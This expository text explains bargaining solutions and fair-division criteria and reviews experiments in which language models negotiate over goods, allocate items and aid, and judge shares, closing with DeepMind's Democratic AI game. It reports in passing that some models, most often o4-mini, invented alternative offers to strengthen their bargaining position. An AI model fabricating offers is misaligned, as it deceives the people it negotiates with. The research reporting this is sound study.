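A small change to the usual prompt could test whether a model responds to need or desert. A researcher could add that the recipient needs $60 for medicine and the dictator needs $40, and then reverse the two amounts. Another version could say that the recipient did 80 percent of the work. A model that still gave $50 every time would be dividing equally. Repeating the prompt without these facts would show how much the model's answers vary when nothing about need or work changes.

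## Language models that negotiate over several goods

When two people haggle over one price, the three bargaining solutions usually agree, as they did when Anna and Ben divided $100. When people negotiate over several goods, they can value each good differently, and the solutions often prescribe different bundles. An experimenter who assigns the values can calculate in advance which bundles each solution prescribes.

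Suppose Eva and Farid have won a camera, a bicycle and a guitar together, and get nothing unless they agree on who takes what. Both want the items only to sell them and value money linearly, but they have different customers.

| Item | Eva can sell it for | Farid can sell it for |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | $300 | $60 |
| Bicycle | $400 | $100 |
| Guitar | $20 | $200 |

They can't pay each other, but they can toss a coin for an item.

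| Solution | Eva gets | Farid gets | Value to Eva and Farid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | camera, bicycle | guitar | $700, $200 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | camera, half a chance of the bicycle | guitar, half a chance of the bicycle | $500, $250 on average |
| Egalitarian | camera | bicycle, guitar | $300, $300 |

All three divisions give Eva the camera and Farid the guitar, so they differ only over the bicycle. The Nash division has the largest product, 140,000. All three items together would bring Eva $720 or Farid $360, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person about 69 percent of their own total.

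### Envy, welfare and total gains

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had language models negotiate over several goods. They treated the choice of a negotiating model as a move in a larger game and looked for equilibria, where nobody gains by switching to another model. They assessed competitiveness and fairness at those equilibria using regret, welfare and envy-freeness. Regret is what a party loses by not choosing the best available strategy, and welfare is usually the sum of the parties' gains. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have the other party's bundle.

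These measures can't identify a bargaining solution. In the example, the Nash division is envy-free and has the highest total value, $900, so someone who only wanted to maximise the total would choose it too. The egalitarian division fails the envy test because Eva could sell Farid's two items for $420 but her camera for only $300. Giving Eva the bicycle and Farid the other two items passes the test, but none of the three solutions selects that division.

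Total gains are an even weaker measure of fairness. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used negotiation cases from a business school, including a job offer with several terms. Twenty-three pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, GPT-5 achieved 96.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0 percent. A high percentage means that the parties found good trades, such as a higher salary in return for a later start date, but even an efficient agreement can give nearly all of the gain to one side.

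### People, models and Bayesian agents trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and custom Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent estimates how likely the other players are to hold various values, revises the estimates after each response, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

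Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades, and people received their gains in real money. The models and the Bayesian agents played the same games, but each group played only against its own kind. The table shows results for the version with three colours.

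| Players | Share of the largest possible total gain | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted proposals | Proposer's average gain, accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o typically offered more chips than it requested, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents requested more than they offered, and the other players often refused. In all four groups, rejected proposals offered fewer chips per chip requested than accepted ones.

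The models were instructed to make as much money as possible and never to propose a losing trade, but some of their proposals would have lost them money. No bargaining solution recommends an agreement that leaves a party worse off than it would be without one, so none can explain those proposals. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue may have taught the models to avoid friction.

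The researchers interpret the people's nearly one-for-one trades as a sign of fairness, and some participants did say they had tried to be fair. But equal numbers of chips need not mean equal gains. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to the seller and $0.60 to the buyer, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the seller trades five blue chips for five green ones, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer only $0.50. Trading them for four green chips would give each player $1.00, the same gains as under all three bargaining solutions. The players did not know each other's values, so, like Navarro and Veszteg's less informed bargainers, they could not aim for equal gains.

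Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered one chip for exactly one other in about 90 percent of their proposals. The researchers attribute this pattern in these models to a habit of repeating simple templates. The ratio alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right for either group.

### A car deal measured against the Nash solution

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) measured how far agreements were from the Nash solution. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers drew random weights for how much each side cared about each term, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scaled each side's utility from 0 for walking away to 1 for its ideal contract.

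The models' deals were on average 0.240 from the Nash solution when neither side knew the other's priorities and 0.228 when both received a ranked summary of them. With Eva's and Farid's utilities on the same scale, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are 0.31 apart in a straight line. The deals were about three quarters of that distance from the Nash solution, too far to suggest that the models were following it. They were much closer to the nearest efficient contract, at average distances of 0.084 and 0.053. This suggests that the deals differed from the Nash solution more in how they divided the gains than in how much they wasted.

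The averages also fit poorly with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which would give both sides the same score. Without information, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.450. The scale may explain part of this gap. The seller's permitted prices went up to $55,000, but the buyer could pay at most $45,000. If the seller's ideal contract used the higher price, no agreement could have given the seller a score of 1.

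A separate experiment varied which side received the summary. The models did learn the other side's priorities. Halfway through the negotiation, more than 70 percent of informed buyers' inferences about the seller's main priorities were correct. Yet informing only the seller raised the buyer's average from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign that sellers benefited. The share of negotiations ending without a deal rose from 13 to 22 percent.

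Cosentino and colleagues traced this to one-sided concessions. When a model moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained little or nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not; the difference averaged less than $1,000.

Requiring each offer to state a concession and a demand in return didn't help much. For informed pairs, the average distance from the Nash solution fell from 0.228 to 0.207, a change within the margin of error, while the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent.

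Informed sellers gave way to the buyers, but the buyers did not do the same for the sellers, even though the same model played both roles. The sellers' concessions therefore probably don't reflect fairness, since a principle that treats the parties alike would not normally favour whoever is called the buyer.

### Opening offers as a rival explanation

In the same experiment, the final price depended only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price, and much more on the first price either side proposed. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

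Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, measured how closely final prices followed opening offers in 100 price negotiations in which each model played against itself. The item cost the seller between 20 and 40 units and was worth between 60 and 80 to the buyer. The researchers converted each price to a scale from 0, the seller's cost, to 1, the buyer's value. The rank correlation between opening offer and final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that the negotiations ranked in the same order by opening offer as by final price.

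The method may exaggerate the effect of opening offers on final prices. If every seller opened at 50 and every pair settled at 47, the opening would have no visible effect in ordinary units. But on the converted scale, both prices would rise and fall together as the seller's cost and the buyer's value changed, producing a high correlation. Assigning opening offers at random would give better evidence of cause and effect.

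The sellers favoured round numbers, especially 50, whatever their costs, which makes some agreements look more principled than they are. All three bargaining solutions set the price halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and that midpoint averages exactly 50 with the ranges in this experiment. A pair that always settled at 50, without considering the cost or the value, would miss the midpoint by only about 3.3 units on average, out of an average total gain of 40.

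Ríos and colleagues varied the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value from 10 to 90. The three solutions would split the gain equally at every gap, but with Claude, the seller did better at small gaps and the buyer at large ones, and they were level only near 50. With Gemini, the crossover came at about 65. An experiment that tested each model only at its crossover gap would have found perfect agreement with all three solutions.

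Tactics also appear to affect the split. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The model with the highest share of the gains opened far above cost when selling and then conceded gradually. It also closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly got the lowest share as a buyer and completed the fewest purchases.

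Comparing five models isn't enough to establish that the opening offers caused these results, since the models differ in other ways. The instructions also recommended aggressive openings, so the tournament partly tested how well each model followed that advice. Even so, a model that consistently gets more than half is not following any of the three solutions.

Training can change the split as well. Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the share the models obtained but led them to close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error reversed the drop in deals but lost some of the extra share. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, covering more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, similarly reports that more capable models raise joint efficiency and take more from weaker opponents. The weighted Nash solution could describe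 such results, but only as a forecast.

Some models seem to favour one role regardless of the circumstances. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes GPT-4.1 nano as favouring sellers and GPT-4o mini as favouring buyers. It also reports that some models, most often o4-mini, invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. Under all three solutions, an arbitrator who believed such an offer was real would give more to the model that invented it.

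### Landing near a solution and aiming at it

None of these studies compares its agreements with all three bargaining solutions, though existing data would allow it. In the chip game, the researchers know every player's values in dollars, so they could calculate what each solution would give the three players and compare that with what the players actually gained. In the car negotiations, the weights and permitted ranges determine the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The egalitarian solution also needs a common unit for the buyer's and seller's utilities, which the experiment does not supply. An analyst could try several units and report how much the result depends on them.

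Average distances would need a baseline, such as the distance of an efficient contract picked at random. Using the random variation in the weights would be more informative. If the models follow the Nash solution, their agreements should shift when the weights shift that solution, even among negotiations with the same opening price. If anchoring determines the outcome, agreements should follow the opening price instead.

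Showing that a model aims at a solution is harder. In most of these experiments the models did not know the other side's values, and even the informed car dealers saw only a ranking of priorities, so none of them could calculate the Nash solution exactly. A fairer test would give a model both sets of values and then change one feature at a time.

For example, suppose Farid finds customers who pay 4.5 times as much for everything. A model that follows the Nash solution would still give Eva the camera and the bicycle, and one that follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still toss a coin for the bicycle. An egalitarian model would now give Eva the bicycle and about a 22 percent chance of the guitar. A model that maximises total value would give the bicycle to Farid, who can now sell it for $450. If all the values stay the same but the model's answer changes when Eva rather than Farid makes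 the first offer, the model is not following any of these rules.

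## Language models as impartial allocators

A language model that divides goods between other people has nothing to gain from the result, and the recipients cannot threaten it. Its choices are therefore closer to moral judgements than a negotiator's offers are. Konow created the same arrangement with people by asking unpaid outsiders to divide two workers' earnings.

Most researchers who test language models in this role score the models' divisions with criteria from the study of fair division, a field between economics and computer science. These criteria resemble some bargaining solutions but do not use a disagreement point.

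### Envy-freeness and equitability

As in the case of Eva and Farid, a division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's bundle. It is equitable if the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods and two people, here called Gita and Hugo.

| Item | Value to Gita | Value to Hugo |
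|---|---|---|
| Clock | 45 | 35 |
| Lamp | 20 | 40 |
| Rug | 35 | 25 |

If nobody can split an item or toss a coin for it, the criteria select different divisions.

| Gita gets | Hugo gets | Values (Gita, Hugo) | Criterion it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Lamp | 45, 40 | Envy-free |
| Rug | Clock | 35, 35 | Equitable |
| Clock | Lamp, rug | 45, 65 | Maximin |
| Clock, rug | Lamp | 80, 40 | Highest total |

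The equitable division leaves the lamp unused, and Gita would rather have Hugo's clock. The maximin division also makes her envious, because she values the lamp and the rug together at 55.

These conflicts arise because the goods can't be divided. If Gita takes the rug, Hugo takes the lamp and they toss a coin for the clock, each gets 57.5 on average. That division is equitable and maximin, and neither would want to swap before the toss. If both start from nothing, it is also the egalitarian solution and, since each person values all three items at 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution instead gives Gita a 68 percent chance of the clock.

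Equitability and maximin, like the egalitarian solution, compare one person's values with another's. If we double all of Hugo's numbers, the division that gave them 35 each now gives Gita 35 and Hugo 70. Envy-freeness judges the shares using only each person's own numbers, so doubling Hugo's doesn't change who envies whom.

The difference matters in the 20 mg version of the fruit problem. When asked about needs, most respondents wanted to equalise the vitamins by giving Jones four grapefruit, but Jones would get more from Smith's eight grapefruit than from his own four. If Smith has all the avocados, the division is envy-free only when Jones gets at least six grapefruit. An allocator who insists on envy-freeness therefore cannot choose the division most respondents wanted.

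### Composing a division

Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put to people in a 2007 questionnaire. Each problem listed how much each of a few people valued three to six goods, and some added a sum of money. Hosseini and Khanna asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

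They sorted the answers by the exact combination of criteria that each one met. The table shows the two most common combinations.

| Who divided | Most common | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| People | Exactly equal values (12.4%) | Envy-free (9.9%) |
| GPT-4o | Efficient (20.4%) | Highest total (11.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Efficient (14.9%) | Envy-free and efficient (14.8%) |
| Llama 3 70B | Highest total (30.8%) | Efficient (26.0%) |
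| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Envy-free (19.0%) | Efficient (16.8%) |

No single combination dominated among people or most of the models. People and models differed most clearly on equality. In one problem, only one division gave everyone exactly the same value, and 32.6 percent of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models still did not propose the equal division when Hosseini and Khanna changed two of the problems to make every other division much more unequal.

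The models gave some weight to fairness. Claude chose an envy-free division in 51.1 percent of its answers, compared with 43.8 percent for people. Like people, the models often left a good unused when handing it out would have caused envy.

But counting answers this way favours criteria that many divisions satisfy. Each problem usually had several efficient or envy-free divisions but only one equitable division. An allocator choosing at random would seldom pick the equitable one, so the models' rarely choosing it is not enough to show that they were biased against equality.

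### Using money to even things out

Money makes equality easier to reach because an allocator can give a little more to whoever is behind. One problem had 5 units of money and three people with the following values.

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets item 1, person 2 gets item 2 and person 3 gets item 3, the values are 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45. In the survey, 55.1 percent of people found this division. GPT-4o gave it in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini in 2 percent, while Claude and Llama never gave it.

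The third person still envies the first, because the third person values the first item at 50. Giving the third person the money instead removes the envy and leaves the second person with 40. Only 12.7 percent of people did this, and Gemini was the only model that did, in 4 percent of its answers. The highest possible total is 140, but reaching it requires giving the third person two items, which leaves the first person with at most 5.

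In another set of problems, most of the models usually reached the highest total. The total reveals little about how they divided the money, since a unit of money adds the same amount whoever gets it. When everyone valued the goods identically, all the models except GPT-4o split the money equally. The bundles of goods were unequal, so this seemingly fair split preserved the inequality.

### Picking a division from a menu

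Hosseini and Khanna then asked the models to choose from four or five ready-made divisions, largely taken from the most common human answers. GPT-4o chose the exactly equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems. Claude chose it more than 70 percent of the time in every problem except the one with money described above. In two problems where the equal division met no other criterion, both models chose it more than 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Llama chose equal divisions in less than 2 percent of their answers, and Gemini usually chose the division with the highest total.

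The gap for GPT-4o and Claude suggests that they had trouble finding equal divisions. Their explanations support this, since the models tended to hand out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, and sometimes compared numbers wrongly. In the example of Gita and Hugo, giving each item to whoever values it more produces values of 80 and 40, and an allocator who works that way may never consider the division with equal values.

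Even when told that it cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced an inequality-minimising division only about 17 percent of the time, and the other models did worse. A model that fails in this way may also fail to achieve goals it already has. Working through an example problem first helped GPT-4o and Claude only in some cases.

The menu may also have influenced the models' answers. People had composed their own divisions, whereas the models chose from a short list narrowed by people's answers. Telling the models how many people had chosen each option changed every model's favourite. The menu results are therefore better evidence that GPT-4o and Claude recognise equality as fair than that they would divide equally on their own.

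### Fairness and the total value

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) replaced the ten hand-made problems with tens of thousands of random ones and 4,835 real cases from Spliddit.org, a website for dividing goods. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the goods "fairly" and to return only the division, without reasoning.

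Their main measure of fairness is envy-freeness up to one good. A division meets it if, whenever one person envies another's bundle, removing a single item from that bundle would end the envy. A partial score records how close the division comes. If the most envious person values their own bundle at 35 and someone else's, without its best item, at 100, the score is 35 percent.

For comparison, the researchers used an algorithm that maximises the product of the values people place on their own shares. This gives the Nash solution when everyone starts from nothing and the goods can't be allocated by lottery.

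| Allocator | Average score for envy-freeness up to one good | Average share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Nash algorithm | 100% | 86% |

The models achieved higher totals than the Nash algorithm but left people much more envious.

Cookson and colleagues also varied how much the people's total values differed. At one extreme everyone had the same total, and at the other, one person's total could be nine times another's. As the spread grew, the models' fairness scores fell quickly, while the total value of their allocations stayed close to the maximum.

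The fall in the fairness score is good evidence that these models do not follow the Nash solution. Neither the Nash division nor anybody's envy depends on the unit, so a model that ignored the unit should have kept roughly the same score. The egalitarian solution does depend on the unit, but it gives more goods to the person with small numbers. The models instead favoured people with large numbers, as the utilitarian rule does.

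Whether this is a moral error depends on whether the numbers measure needs or tastes, which Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents treated very differently. The researchers did not specify which in their prompts. The models divided in much the same way in all three settings tested, which were objects for people, heirlooms for siblings and machines for teams. But these settings did not test the difference between needs and tastes, because a sibling may want an heirloom strongly or weakly without needing it.

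The models came closer to equal treatment on the Spliddit problems, where every user had the same 1,000 points to divide among the goods. They were also more likely to give everyone the same number of items when there were as many goods as people, even if this lowered the total.

### Presentation and instructions

By default, the prompt had a line for each person, listing that person's value for every good. When it had a line for each good instead, Claude and Gemini achieved higher total value but lower fairness scores, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Cookson and colleagues suggest that listing everyone's values for a good together makes it easier for a model to give the good to whoever values it most.

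If so, some of the apparent fairness in the default format came from failing to find the highest total. No principle of fair division can explain the change, because both formats contain the same information.

The researchers also tried to make the models follow envy-freeness up to one good. Defining the criterion and calling it fair raised the scores, but they still fell as people's totals spread out. Presenting the task as a mathematical puzzle, with no mention of fairness or goods, worked best. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed level as the totals spread out, though Claude's allocations still favoured the total. The researchers infer that the word "fair" brings in the models' existing concepts of fairness, which compete with the stated criterion. All versions of the instruction worked less well as the number of people grew, so difficulty probably also played a part.

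An earlier draft of the research, *Don't Try This at Home*, also told the models to maximise the product of everyone's values. Naming this or another criterion instead of asking for "fairness" made only a small difference, so a model given the formula for the Nash solution will not necessarily apply it.

### Judging one's own share

A model can also judge a division made by someone else. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that 150 people had already answered. The questions cast the respondent as one of four pirates sharing ten items, so the model was no longer impartial. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. Proportionality requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. This share meets that standard because a quarter of $236 is $59.

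Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable. Others could keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair. The table shows how often four of the participants judged a share fair. The first two columns cover shares that were proportional, or that fell somewhat short of proportional but met a weaker standard.

| Participant | Saw only own share | Saw every share | Asked if the share was acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
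|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

Most of the models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, and most other divisions less often. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.6 Terra became less satisfied when they could see a bundle they would rather have.

The question's wording affected people at least as much as it affected most models. When asked about swapping, people judged shares fair 42 percentage points less often, compared with 4 points less often for GPT-5.6 Terra. DeepSeek-R1 judged shares fair more often. People who swap a share for a better one may still think the first share was fair, so the two questions probably measure different things.

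The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and a smaller DeepSeek model suggests how the question affects their answers. When the models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Another language model classified this reasoning, and its labels agreed substantially with a second classifier's. This agreement supports the labels, but the reasoning a model writes may not be what determined its answer.

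Self-interest was clearest in the swaps. Most models never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while a substantial minority of people did. Phi-4 and two Gemini 2.5 models also made more swaps that benefited only themselves. Yet all the models took more than 80 percent of the opportunities for swaps that harmed neither side, while people took less than half. A preference for efficient trades could therefore explain part of what looks like selfishness, but not the swaps that helped only the model.

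Han and colleagues then trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptable shares, but mainly by repeating the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 percent. The researchers attribute these results to the small amount of data and do not claim that such training can never work. More capable models did not do much better either. Phi-4, the smallest model, gave the same answer as the corresponding person 67 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

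### Why the findings disagree

The three studies appear to reach different conclusions about envy. The models in Hosseini and Khanna's study often produced envy-free divisions, those in Cookson and colleagues' study gave up envy-freeness for a higher total, and those in Han and colleagues' study gave envy-freeness more priority than people did.

The number of goods could account for much of the first disagreement. Claude often gave each person one item they valued highly and did not hand out the rest. In Gita and Hugo's case, this gives her the clock and him the lamp, which is envy-free. Cookson and colleagues' standard problem had 15 goods for five people and required the model to hand out all of them. Giving each good to whoever values it most can then leave one person with many goods and another with almost none. Similar habits could produce an envy-free division in a small problem and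 a very unequal one in a large problem.

Judging a share is also easier than composing a division. Han and colleagues' prompts stated what each visible bundle was worth to the pirate, so a model could detect envy by comparing a few totals. This may be why models that cannot reliably construct an envy-free division still require one when judging a share. GPT-4o's and Claude's choices from a menu of divisions support this explanation. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama chose unequal divisions even from a menu, so the difficulty of composing a division cannot be the whole explanation.

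The word "fairness" causes further misunderstanding because studies use it differently. Hosseini and Khanna contrast people's preference for equal values with the models' preference for envy-free or efficient divisions. Cookson and colleagues contrast envy-freeness with total value. A model that produces the envy-free division in the money problem would therefore count as insufficiently equal in the first study and as fair in the second.

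The results on self-interest also seem to conflict with the generous dictators in earlier experiments. The difference in tasks may explain this. A dictator is told to divide money, whereas Han and colleagues' pirates decide whether they would like to swap, which encourages them to think about their own gain. When Hosseini and Khanna made a model one of the recipients, some answers favoured the model and others sacrificed its share. These explanations remain tentative because the main experiments used different models. A researcher could test them by having one model divide a set of goods, choose a division of the same goods from a menu, and judge a division of them as a recipient.

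### Need, luck and responsibility

All these problems specify how much people value the goods but not why. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk 2026) comes closer to testing moral reasons. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people appealing for help with medical bills, rent or education, and varied the cause of their trouble. In one case, everyone needs a month's rent. One person was laid off after weak sales, another quit hoping to find better work, and a third lost a job through drinking. A fourth also lost a job through drinking but has started treatment and stopped drinking.

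On average, people whose problem had an external cause received $469 more than people whose own choice had caused it. The latter group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. People who had sought treatment or taken similar steps received $795 more than those who had not. These differences are large, since an equal share among five claimants is $2,000, and they were larger in most of the more capable models.

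A rule based only on the size of the need would have paid all four tenants the same. The models instead paid more for need caused by bad luck than for need caused by choice, as a liberal egalitarian rule recommends. The payment for treatment is harder to interpret. It could reward effort, which is a form of desert, or reflect a guess that a sober tenant will use the money better. Lukk had no human answers to the same appeals, so he could compare the models only with general survey patterns on who deserves welfare. He warns against treating those patterns as a standard of justice.

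The models did ignore some features that no account of fairness treats as relevant. When appeals differed only in names suggesting race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. But when the appeals also told different stories, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. A model may therefore treat people less equally in ordinary use than in an obvious test of bias.

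### Who should get the kidney

Models gave responsibility much less weight in a medical case. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged their own health by drinking, taking drugs, smoking or eating badly. On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42, and 19 model configurations averaged 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose at random and said it would be unfair to decide by behaviour.

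In most model families, letting the models reason for longer brought their ratings of responsibility closer to people's. It did not make them base their choices on those ratings, and if anything it made them more likely to choose at random. These ratings and choices are consistent, since someone can think a smoker is responsible for smoking without thinking that smokers deserve to lose medical care. The models were also more likely than people to excuse patients who could not have known about the risk.

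The option of a lottery may explain why models penalise drinkers who need rent but not drinkers who need a kidney. Lukk's models had to put a dollar figure on each claim, whereas a kidney cannot be divided and a random choice treats both patients equally. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models rarely chose a coin toss even when they could. When forced to choose between patients who differed in one respect, the models in that study mostly favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

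The scenario descriptions may explain this better. Dickerson and colleagues gave each patient's age, number of dependants and drinking habits, so a model could prefer the lighter drinker because the transplant seemed more likely to succeed. The later scenario stated that the other patient got the treatment because of the drinker's behaviour, which draws attention to whether that reason is fair. The studies also used different sets of models, so the wording may not be the only cause.

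Neither kidney experiment can separate desert from need or expected benefit unless the patients' medical prospects are the same. Asking one model the same question sixty times is much less informative than asking sixty people, because the model's answers vary less. Across the choices in Dickerson and colleagues' study, people picked the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, whereas the models listed did so between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time.

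### Identical numbers, different reasons

No published experiment appears to have given language models the fruit problem, or the choice between merit and luck that Preuss and colleagues gave business students. The decisive test of whether a model responds to need would present the needs and tastes versions of the fruit problem with identical numbers.

The original problem is well known, so a researcher should change the story and the amounts. Suppose there are 30 tins of fish and 30 tins of beans. One person absorbs 60 milligrams of a vitamin from each tin of fish and none from the beans, and the other absorbs 15 milligrams from each tin of either food. In the taste version, these figures are instead the number of cents each person would pay for a tin. If both start from nothing, the rules give all the beans to the second person and divide the fish as follows.

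| Rule | Tins of fish for the first person, needs | Tins of fish for the first person, tastes | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, maximin | 12 | 12 | 720, 720 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 20 | 20 | 1200, 600 |
| Nash, utilitarian | 30 | 30 | 1800, 450 |

A model that gives the first person 12 tins in the needs version and 30 in the taste version is not following any of these rules. A model that gives 20 in both versions may be following the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and changing the disagreement point would test that explanation. A model that gives 30 in both may be following either the Nash solution or the utilitarian rule, and multiplying the second person's figures by five would distinguish between them.

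Both versions should list the resulting totals. Half the prompts should ask the model to compose a division and half should offer a menu, since GPT-4o and Claude answered so differently in the two formats. The researcher should also swap the order of the two people and replace the fish with another food. If those changes affect the answer as much as switching from needs to tastes does, the model is responding to wording rather than to need. A third version that calls the numbers "points" would show how a model interprets numbers with no stated meaning, as in Cookson and colleagues' prompts.

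Testing how a model treats luck and effort requires a separate experiment. In Preuss and colleagues' framework, a number measures how much luck determines which worker earns more, from 0 (performance alone) to 1 (luck alone). A researcher could keep both workers' earnings fixed, raise this number in steps, and ask a model how much to transfer from the winner to the loser. A model that divides money according to desert would transfer more as luck played a larger part.

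## Redistribution rules designed by machine learning

Researchers can set a goal and have a machine-learning system search for a rule that meets it, rather than ask a language model which division is fair. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made winning votes the goal. Their method, Democratic AI, produced a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint investment. Overall, a majority of the people who tried the rule preferred it to strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules.

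### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a referee divides it. One player receives 10 coins in every round, and the other three receive equal endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. The researchers assigned the endowments at random, so nobody had earned a larger one.

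Suppose player i has an endowment of eᵢ and contributes cᵢ, and the contributions add up to C. The three rival rules pay player i as follows:

- **Strict egalitarian:** 1.6C/4.
- **Libertarian:** 1.6cᵢ.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** 1.6C × (cᵢ/eᵢ)/P, where P is the sum of the four players' fractions cᵢ/eᵢ.

If the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 and everyone contributes everything, the 16 coins grow to 25.6, a gain of 9.6. If all four players keep their coins when they cannot agree, the disagreement point is (10, 2, 2, 2). If they also value coins linearly, all three bargaining solutions split the gain equally, so each player gains 2.4 coins.

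The table also shows a case in which the rich player contributes only 4 coins and keeps 6. The fund then grows from 10 coins to 16.

| Rule | Rich player, all contribute everything | Each poor player | Rich player, after contributing only 4 | Each poor player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Libertarian | 16.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
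| All three bargaining solutions | 12.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

When everyone contributes everything, the strict and liberal egalitarian rules produce the same division, even though only the liberal rule takes contributions into account. Both leave the rich player with 6.4 coins, fewer than the 10 they could have kept, so no bargaining solution would select that division from this starting point. The bargaining solutions make everyone better off but preserve the rich player's 8-coin lead, which came from a random draw.

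As with Clara and Dan, other disagreement points would give the divisions in the other rows. The bargaining solutions would give everyone 6.4 if nobody could keep any coins without an agreement, and the libertarian division if each player could invest alone at the same rate of growth.

The rules also give players different incentives to contribute. A player who contributes one more coin gets back 0.4 coins under the strict egalitarian rule and 1.6 under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if the poor players contribute everything, the rich player gets back less than 0.9 coins for each extra coin and so earns the most by contributing nothing. The bargaining division corresponds to a rule that returns each player's contribution and splits the growth equally, so that player i receives cᵢ + 0.15C. Each extra coin then returns 1.15 coins, so every player gains by contributing.

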